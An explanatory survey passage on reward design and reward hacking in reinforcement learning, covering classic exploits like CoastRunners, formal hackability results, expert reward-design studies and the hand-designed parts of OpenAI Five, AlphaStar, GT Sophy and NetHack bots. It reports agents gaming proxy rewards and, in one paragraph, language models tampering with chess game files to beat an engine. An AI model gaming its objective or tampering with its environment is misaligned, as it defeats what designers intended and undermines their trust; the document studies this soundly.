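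The harder task was to ride to a goal a kilometre away. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Half of every circle took the bicycle closer to the goal, so every lap earned a reward. A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would have penalised the other half, as it penalises backward steps in the corridor.

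Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults to bonuses that did not come from a potential. In one case, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer agent for touching the ball, because possession matters. The agent stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as it could. With a potential of 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, touching the ball would earn γ, and letting go on the next step would lose 1, which discounts to γ. Each touch and release would add up to 0, so the agent would gain no net bonus from vibrating, though it would still need a reward for scoring goals.

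OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a fault that potential-based shaping could not have removed. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

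Potential-based shaping would have changed the return of every policy by the same amount, so circling would still have earned more than finishing. The designers first had to replace the score, perhaps with a reward for crossing the finish line. A potential based on distance along the course could then have helped the agent get there. OpenAI suggested other remedies, including imitation of human players and occasional human feedback. It also considered having an agent infer a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road does little harm might also leave it where doing so is dangerous.

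Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in ordinary Atari games, with agents circling for small repeated rewards in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, as Pan and colleagues note. In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to run away endlessly when nothing penalised them for leaving the play area.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the problem. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They are unhackable if they never do, although one may treat two policies as equal when the other does not.

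Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is not, because it ranks cleaning the attic (truly worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (truly worth 2). Rewarding every room equally can fail too. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3). Roughly, a designer can leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing that remains.

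The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learning agents choose actions partly at random, which makes safety much harder. Suppose that coming first, second or third in a race is truly worth 3, 2 or 0, and the proxy pays 1 for first or second place and 0 for third. The proxy never reverses the true order of any two single results. But a policy that always comes second earns 1 from the proxy and is truly worth 2, while a policy that comes first in nine races out of ten and third in the other earns 0.9 on average and is truly worth 2.7.

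Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy reward must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Potential-based shaping is safe because it keeps the true reward's ranking of all policies.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is

J(π) = Σ<sub>s,a</sub> R(s, a) F<sup>π</sup>(s, a),

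where F<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Each reward function therefore increases in one fixed direction in the space of these visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

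Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, because there are gaps between the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs one more condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so the proxy must agree completely with the true reward, disagree with it completely, or rate every policy the same, which makes it useless. The paper also studies agents that plan in an imperfect simulation of their environment. Errors in the simulation can reverse the ranking of policies just as errors in the reward can, and here even a finite list does not guarantee that a safe, useful approximation exists.

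These theorems are less alarming than they may sound, because they count a proxy as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and acknowledge that designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It takes a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts the proxy as hackable only if optimising it yields a lower true return than the reference policy does. The CoastRunners score would probably count as hackable, with ordinary human play as the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs are not hackable in this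 narrower sense.

### Do stronger agents exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues tested this by writing nine faulty rewards, training networks of different sizes on them, and then measuring the true reward. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
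| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
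| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic task that rewarded average speed, small networks learned to let a car merge onto a highway, which briefly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

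Riverraid, the only game in the experiment, gave the mildest results. In one version, the agent had to keep its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they gained points by passing checkpoints. A few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. In the version that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did, as the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

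Pan and colleagues designed the faults themselves, so five failures out of nine cannot be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. Network size is also only a rough measure of ability. The sudden changes are more worrying, because a designer who sees a weak agent behave well cannot assume that a stronger one trained on the same reward will too. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they list scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, where guessing scores 50%.

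### How experts choose rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards on purpose, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people try to write good ones. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, they asked 30 people with experience or training in RL to design a reward for a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

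The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They could have simply used the score, by giving a reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97% of them shaped the reward. The final rewards made the right policy optimal in 83% of cases when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

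One participant gave the agent −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps, even though the numbers look like a plausible rating of the four situations. The walk to the food can take nine steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing it without becoming thirsty again. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated situations this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

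A reward that works with one learning algorithm can also fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with the same Q-learning program at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two resulting rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07, and one reward worked about seven times as well at 0.8 as at 0.99. Of 22 participants whose rewards could be compared, 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In the most striking example, the dropped reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger during training, compared with 1,031 for the final one.

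The researchers ran these comparisons with their own settings instead of the participants', so the final rewards may have worked well with the programs the participants had tuned. But a reward that works only with its designer's settings describes the task poorly. The study used a single tiny game, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. Designing rewards by trial and error is common, though. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, found the same practice in every publication they surveyed.

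Some recent robot designers check whether an agent could earn more by exploiting the reward than by reaching the goal. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) rewards a bicycle for moving and gives it a higher reward for standing still once it reaches the final zone. Every episode has the same length, so arriving earlier always increases the undiscounted total, and the bicycle cannot gain by riding in circles. Discounting weakens this incentive far from the finish. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so the designers rely on the reward for moving to guide the bicycle over long distances.

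*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) rewards a soccer robot for reducing its distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal, instead of for each touch. It gives these rewards only while the robot tracks the ball continuously, because a sudden correction in the ball's estimated position could look like progress. It also suspends the reward for approaching the ball when a dribble sends the ball ahead towards the goal, since the robot would otherwise lose reward for kicking it. In principle this reopens a small loophole, because the robot can earn reward for catching up with the ball without having lost any when the ball moved away. But it can do this only while the ball is advancing towards the goal, which is what the designers want.

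### Are hand-written rules safer?

A hand-written rule can also be a proxy for what the designer wants. *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* describes ISIS, a team of soccer-playing programs whose designers first told the players to shoot at a corner of the goal. Corners are usually hard to defend, but small differences in the shooter's position sometimes changed the outcome dramatically, and the rule failed. The designers turned to a learned shooting skill instead.

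The ISIS rule produced bad shots, but no part of the program searched for situations in which shooting at a corner would look good and work badly. Chess programs do something close to that. A program that uses Shannon's piece values and looks only one move ahead will take a defended pawn with its queen, because the capture raises its score by 1 and it does not search as far as the reply, which loses the queen, worth 9. The weights are hand-designed and readable, yet the search selects positions that they overrate. Programmers added quiescence search to prevent this. Rules are therefore open to much the same problem as rewards whenever a program optimises over them.

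Rules also leave cases out. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a Google self-driving car met a cyclist who was balancing almost motionless at a junction. Each time the cyclist rocked the bicycle, the car stopped, and the cyclist said it was stuck for almost two minutes. The magazine attributed this to programming that recognised moving cyclists but not one balancing on the spot. The car failed cautiously, but an agent that maximises reward has no particular reason to stop in an unfamiliar situation.

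Sensible rules can also conflict. A designer might improve the two-line Pong policy by adding "when the ball is moving away, return to the centre". If the paddle is above the centre and the ball is moving away above it, the old rule moves the paddle up and the new one moves it down. The designer can settle this by giving one rule priority, but the number of pairs to check for conflicts grows quickly, from 45 with 10 rules to 4,950 with 100.

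The strongest argument for rules is that people can find and correct a single mistake. In Zhao and colleagues' Pong controller, for example, the language model could replace its wrong guess about the paddle without relearning how to follow the ball. A designer who changes a reward usually has to train the agent again, and the new policy may act differently in any situation. But people can tell what a rule does by reading it more reliably than they can predict how changing it will affect the results. Stockfish's developers could read every line of their old evaluation function but still needed thousands of games to find out whether an edit had helped.

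Hand-designed rules are safer in a limited sense. When no search or training optimises against them, a mistake tends to produce weak play that a person can trace to the faulty rule, rather than skilful play towards the wrong goal. Rules also avoid a separate problem, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, as happened in the platform game CoinRun.

### When a language model writes the reward

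In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions as code. GPT-4 uses a description of the task and the simulator's source code to generate several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and sends the results back to GPT-4, which then generates improved versions. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics.

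Eureka automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied, and it can try far more rewards than a person can. It trained its agents only with PPO, so its rewards could be tuned to that algorithm, as the participants' rewards were to theirs. Most importantly, people still supplied the task score used to choose the best reward. In CoastRunners, that score might well have been the game's own points, and Eureka would then have looked for rewards that made the boat circle more efficiently. The 2026 method that uses a model only to supply a potential would not have helped either, because it preserves whichever policy is already best under the score.

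A language model can also exploit a specification without any new training. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told several models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game's files without any suggestion from the researchers. Both are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Older models such as GPT-4o tampered with the files only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

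The engine was far too strong for these models to beat fairly, so the experiment is little guide to how often they would cheat in a game they could win. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the source of a reward as a special case of reward hacking, since a designer could in principle penalise it like any other unwanted behaviour. A simpler protection in chess is to give the program no actions except legal moves. Shannon's program was limited in this way, so it could not have cheated as these models did, however badly its weights were chosen.

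## How much was hand-designed in the agents that beat top human players of video games?

A trained network made nearly all the decisions during play in OpenAI Five, DeepMind's AlphaStar and Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, which people often cite as victories of learning over hand design. But people had shaped much of what the networks learned from. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019 after training on a hand-made reward with 21 terms, although experts often write poor rewards even for a tiny grid game.

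### OpenAI Five: a reward with 21 terms

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for each hero, and the winner is known only at the end.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the whole reward. OpenAI's team wrote it at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of its terms:

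| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
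| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. Early in a game, a hero that collects 1,000 gold earns a reward of 6, more than it would get for winning.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that its guarantee doesn't apply. The gold term breaks the required form because a hero earns reward for gaining gold but loses none when it spends the gold or dies and drops some, so the rewards don't cancel as they would with a potential. The health term is closer to that form, because a hero that loses health and then recovers it ends up with roughly the same total reward as before.

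The designers then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which made the game zero-sum, so one team's gain was always the other's loss. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise have far outweighed early ones. After half an hour, the factor is 0.6³, or about 0.22.

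The last adjustment, "team spirit", shared rewards among the five heroes. If hero i earns ρ<sub>i</sub> and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started at 0.3 so that each hero got clear feedback on its own fighting, then gradually raised τ to 1, which matches the aim of winning as a team.

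### What stayed scripted, and how well it played

Hand-written rules still made some decisions in the final version of OpenAI Five. Each hero bought items and improved its abilities in a fixed order. Other rules controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes, and chose which items to keep ready for use. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could eventually do better without these scripts, but it reached superhuman level before they had removed them. They chose heroes before a game by combining the network's predicted chance of winning with minimax search, the method Shannon had proposed for chess.

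The network also played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Instead of an image of the screen, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game at every step, including information that a person would have to click through menus to find.

Training OpenAI Five took ten months. OpenAI reported in 2018 that it was playing about 180 years of Dota every day on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors. In April 2019, it beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, losing 42. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without those, the rate is 99.0%. Two games against OG were too few to show that the agent had no easy weaknesses. The public games are better evidence, although 29 teams found a way to win.

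In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on the full five-hero game without the elaborate reward, using only wins and losses. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, had written of OpenAI's earlier one-on-one agent that learning this way would be "insane", though just about possible. Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. Their agent reached 155, compared with 254 for the version that beat OG and about 105 for a scripted agent that OpenAI had written, which could beat beginners but not amateurs.

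An agent could learn to beat a simple rule-based agent without the detailed reward, but it learned much more slowly. Nobody ran the experiment long enough to find out whether rewarding only wins and losses could have produced an agent that beat top human players.

The reward was also an imperfect guide to winning. While investigating a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The change hardly affected its shaped reward, which is probably why training had never produced it. The designers also penalised heroes for leaving their assigned parts of the map, because the agents tended to move around in a group of five. A later test found little benefit from this penalty, so it may have been unnecessary.

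### AlphaStar: learning from a million human games

StarCraft II is a two-player war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command up to hundreds of units, without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used a much simpler reward than OpenAI's: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Most of the human knowledge in their agent came from recorded games.

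An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse the first time it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions that would show that aircraft are worth building. AlphaStar therefore began by learning to predict human actions in 971,000 games between players in the top 22%. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

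Human games continued to influence the network during reinforcement learning. It received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and an extra reward for following a human strategy picked at random. DeepMind summarised each strategy by its *build order* (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a list of everything that appeared later in the game.

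*TacticCraft* (2025) gives an example build order for the Zerg, one of the game's three species, that starts with an Overlord at 0:12, a Hatchery at 0:48, a Spawning Pool at 1:09 and an Extractor at 1:21. AlphaStar's reward depended on the *edit distance* between the human build order and its own, which is roughly the number of additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Leaving out the Extractor would make the distance 1. Each such reward was active only a quarter of the time, and the agent could also play without an assigned strategy, as it did against people.

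### The league and what each part contributed

Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, since strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a league of twelve learning agents and added frozen copies of them as training went on. Three *main agents*, one for each species, tried to beat every player in the league. Three *main exploiters* played only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. Over 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 players.

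Main agents played difficult opponents more often. The chance of choosing an opponent that the agent beats with probability x is proportional to (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats nine times out of ten.

DeepMind removed parts of the system to measure their effects, in tests that used one map, one species and shorter training. The table shows the results alongside ratings for the bots supplied with the game. A bot that does nothing is rated 0.

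| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
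| The same, plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the easiest bot in the table. Starting from imitation made it much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Keeping the agent close to human play during that training added another 380. The human games apparently helped throughout training by stopping the agent from forgetting strategies it had not yet learned to use well. On DeepMind's scale, which differs slightly from the chess one, the 284 points from the two kinds of exploiter correspond to winning about 76% of games.

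A longer run might have done better, so this doesn't show that StarCraft II is impossible to learn from scratch. AlphaZero had learned chess without human games, but it could search ahead with a perfect simulator, and both players in chess can see the whole board.

In 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three species. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, and the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map and could take at most 22 different actions in five seconds, limits that DeepMind set after consulting professional players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that because AlphaStar played anonymously, its opponents had little chance to study it for weaknesses.

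### The rule-based competition

Programmers had been building StarCraft bots for about a decade by then. *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* (2019) names three regular tournaments: the AIIDE and CIG competitions, both attached to academic conferences, and the Student StarCraft AI Competition. According to Vinyals and colleagues, most bots for the original StarCraft combined hand-written rules with other techniques, such as search or build orders chosen from data. No StarCraft bot had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, although the best bots had advantages people lack, such as taking tens of thousands of actions a minute or seeing the whole map at once.

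Many designers combined learned policies with hand-written rules. *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* describes a system in which a network trained on human games chose what to build and a scripted bot handled the details. AlphaStar's designers had the network handle the details too.

The imitation network beat the game's built-in Elite bot in 87% of games, and in 96% after extra training on strong players' games. But the Elite bot is a weak example of hand-written play, because its makers meant it for ordinary customers. The AIIDE bots would be a better test, but they play the original StarCraft, which has different units and rules, so AlphaStar could not have entered their tournament.

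### Gran Turismo Sophy: a reward for good manners

In Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game, a driver has to be fast without barging other cars off the road. Sony's agent, GT Sophy, controlled the steering, accelerator and brake ten times a second. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, call its reward a "hand-tuned linear combination" of these terms:

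- *Progress* is the distance gained along the centre line of the track since the last step. It doesn't count while the car is off the course.
- *Leaving the track* costs the time spent off it multiplied by the square of the speed, so doing it at 200 km/h costs four times as much as at 100. On the very fast Sarthe track, the penalty rises with speed alone.
- *Hitting a wall* costs the time in contact multiplied by the square of the speed, and *tyre slip* has its own penalty on two of the three tracks.
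- *Passing* earns reward for gaining ground on a nearby car and loses the same amount for giving it back.
- *Collisions* carry up to three penalties: one for any contact, one for hitting a car from behind, and one for contact that is probably the agent's fault.

None of the terms rewards winning the race. With the progress reward alone, an agent behind a fast car learned to follow it, which brought plenty of reward with no risk of a crash. The passing term corrected this. An agent trained without it scored about 14.9 points per race in a team test, compared with 19.7 for the full version. Because the term is symmetrical, the agent couldn't gain much by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back, as the bicycle agent had by riding in circles.

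The hand-designed reward terms also made the agents much faster. Agents trained with the full reward averaged about 114.5 seconds a lap on the Maggiore track, close to the best human time. Agents that instead received a fixed penalty per step, the simplest way to reward speed, took more than 130 seconds.

Fair driving was harder to specify because human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision, and their rules are vague. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the designers first penalised every collision. The agent became timid, braking near other cars and letting them through. When the designers made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

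The designers next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They didn't have enough labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. The agent kept causing collisions that the rules didn't cover. About a week before its first public event, test drivers said it would be disqualified for poor sportsmanship. The designers then combined a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, with larger penalties for the worst collisions.

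The choice of training opponents also affected the agent's racing etiquette. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers, which are fairly slow, caused many collisions when they raced better ones. Agents trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and lost. Sony's team therefore chose a mix of opponents by hand. A retired competitive driver helped them pick situations to practise, including overtaking in another car's slipstream. Simple hand-written controllers drove the other car in those exercises so that the agent would meet opponents on both sides of the road.

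In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in separate time trials but lost the team race, 70 points to 86, against four of Japan's best. After more training, a larger network and changes to the rewards and opponents, it won the October rematch 104–52. Excessive contact remained a problem on the Sarthe track, where stewards penalized GT Sophy's cars twice for it and the human team once.

Training GT Sophy produced thousands of slightly different policies, and a human committee chose among them using test results, videos and the opinions of test drivers. On the Sarthe track, GT Sophy used one policy for the crowded start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

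### After 2022

League training later became feasible for other groups. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source agent that was trained this way for 57 days and lost only one game to the Grandmaster players who tested it.

By 2025, many researchers were using StarCraft II to test language models. In *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025), a model beat the Elite bot in a text version of the game after its designers wrote expert tactics and priorities into its instructions. Without the tactics, the model never built the powerful ships it needed, even when it had the resources. Without the priorities, it ran short of gas, one of the game's two resources. Both versions lost to an easier bot, although each played only three games.

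*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) found a similar dependence on the software around the model. Its language model won only 15% of games without a separate planning step, and the win rate fell by 18% without a step that checked its actions. Beating the Elite bot is modest compared with AlphaStar's results, since AlphaStar could do that in 2019 with imitation alone. But these language models had general knowledge from text, and people could give them advice in plain language instead of a reward.

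### Where the hand design went

A referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* for the GT Sophy paper was unimpressed by how much human guidance had gone into the agent, and listed the features, the reward, the practice courses, the opponents and the choice of the final network. Much of this objection also applies to the other two systems.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 21 hand-weighted terms | Win or loss, plus rewards for following human strategies | Progress and passing, minus penalties |
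| Human play used in training | Only to vary the items bought | 971,000 games | None |
| Training opponents | Current and earlier versions of itself | A league with exploiters | A hand-picked mixture |
| Interface | Lists of game data, 17 heroes | Lists of units, a camera, a limit on actions | A track map and the exact positions of nearby cars |
| Rules used during play | Items, abilities and the courier | Only the limit on actions | A fixed switch between policies on one track |

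The referee's objection is fair against the claim that these agents learned from experience alone, but the agents were still not rule-based. The designers didn't specify when OpenAI Five should retreat or where GT Sophy should brake, and champion drivers said they had learned new lines through corners by watching GT Sophy. The designers wrote few instructions for play and instead chose the rewards, training data, opponents and interfaces.

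Some of these choices were more necessary than others. In Dota 2, the detailed reward mainly saved time, at least up to the level that OpenAI tested. Within DeepMind's training budget, the StarCraft II agent needed data from human games to reach Grandmaster, and without it even the easiest bots could beat the agent. More computing power might eventually replace either kind of help, because both games end with a winner and an agent can learn from that. Gran Turismo has no score for fair driving, so someone had to specify which collisions were unacceptable, however long GT Sophy trained.

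## Why did rule-based bots beat neural networks at NetHack?

Trained networks beat top players at Dota 2, StarCraft II and Gran Turismo, but hand-written rules kept their lead much longer in NetHack, an old dungeon game that runs on a text screen. In a 2021 contest, the best rule-based bot scored roughly three to four times as much as the best neural entries. Its developers could write down facts about monsters and food, and plans that took thousands of moves, while the networks had to learn both from the score. Neither kind of bot came close to finishing the game. A language-model agent finished it in September 2026, with the help of code it had written.

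### The game

To win NetHack, a player has to descend about 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, bring it back to the surface and then offer it to a god, which players call *ascending*. The game generates a new dungeon for every attempt, so a memorised sequence of keypresses is useless. Death is permanent, and the next attempt starts from the beginning. Hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects affect one another in ways that the game mostly doesn't explain, so many people learn it from wikis or the source code.

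Winning NetHack usually takes tens of thousands of turns or more, and often hundreds of thousands of keypresses. One key can also do several things. Throwing a dagger usually takes three keys: "t", the dagger's inventory letter, and a direction. At other times, the same letters might move the character or choose a menu item.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

Facebook AI Research released the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets programs play the game, in 2020. A year later the lab's researchers helped run a contest on it, described in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). The contest had prizes for the best agent overall, the best neural agent, the best symbolic agent (one without a neural network) and the best agent from an academic or independent team. Both winning symbolic teams had first meant to enter the neural track, so they hadn't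 started out preferring rules.

The organisers ranked agents by the number of games they won, then by median score, then by mean score. They changed the starting character from game to game, because a Valkyrie is much easier to play than a Tourist. Each finalist could enter three versions of its agent, and each version played 4,096 games. The organisers ran more than half a million evaluation games in total, so luck can't explain a large difference between medians.

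No agent won a game, and the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic bots took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track, according to Hambro and colleagues. *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, a 2023 study of the same contest by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, gives a ratio of over four. They don't explain the difference, but the neural track's winner, RAPH, was partly rule-based, and a comparison with purely neural agents would give a larger ratio.

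AutoAscend's score was still barely above what NetHack players expect of a beginner. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000, but the average winning human game scores 6.98 million. The neural entries had also improved, to nearly five times the median score of the 2020 baseline.

### How AutoAscend works

The first half of AutoAscend keeps track of the game. It reads the text on the screen and records details of every level it has visited, including altars, shops, where each staircase leads and how old each corpse is. It identifies unknown objects by combining clues, such as the price a shop charges for them.

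The second half chooses what to do. The team wrote *strategies*, each handling one kind of behaviour and usually taking many keypresses. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven at the top level, which share smaller routines such as walking to a given square. A controller checks at every step which strategy should run, so an urgent one can interrupt a routine one. If AutoAscend notices a monster while exploring, it switches to the combat strategy. If it then loses too much health, it interrupts combat for emergency healing by potion, healing spell or prayer.

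In combat, AutoAscend uses a formula to score 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions (4 × 8 = 32), wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens many monsters. The team took the damage calculations from NetHack's code and the wiki. AutoAscend's rules also forbid it to strike some monsters at close range, including the floating eye, which can paralyse its attacker.

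Three rules keep it fed:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
- If there are none and the character is hungry, eat rations from the inventory.
- If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The team found that these rules helped a lot, especially with characters weak in combat. Learning the prayer rule by trial and error would be hard, because an agent would have to connect a god's anger with a prayer it made hundreds of turns earlier.

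RAPH used rules for everything except fighting. When a hostile monster came near, a trained network chose among 19 actions, using features the team had designed by hand. The AutoAscend team thought a trained network might similarly improve their own combat formula. RAPH scored lower than AutoAscend, but this is weak evidence against that idea, because RAPH's other rules were different and it seems to have kept its characters on the first level.

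KakaoBrain, which came second in the neural track, trained its networks from scratch for 10 billion steps each and shaped the reward differently for different characters. The Healer gained reward when its health rose and lost reward when its health fell, much like potential-based shaping, while the Ranger got a plain bonus for killing monsters with arrows.

### Teaching networks to copy AutoAscend

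Networks trained from scratch have to find good behaviour before they can learn it. Piterbarg and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to imitate AutoAscend. They changed its code to record which strategy chose each keypress, then ran it for 109,907 games to create HiHack, a dataset of more than three billion steps.

Their starting point was the network from the best purely neural entry in the contest. It was an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and it learned to predict AutoAscend's next key. They then tried three changes:

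- *Hierarchy.* One part of the network predicts which strategy AutoAscend is using, and that prediction selects a separate part to choose the key.
- *A larger network.* The LSTM summarises the whole game so far, and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, examines the last 64 steps in detail.
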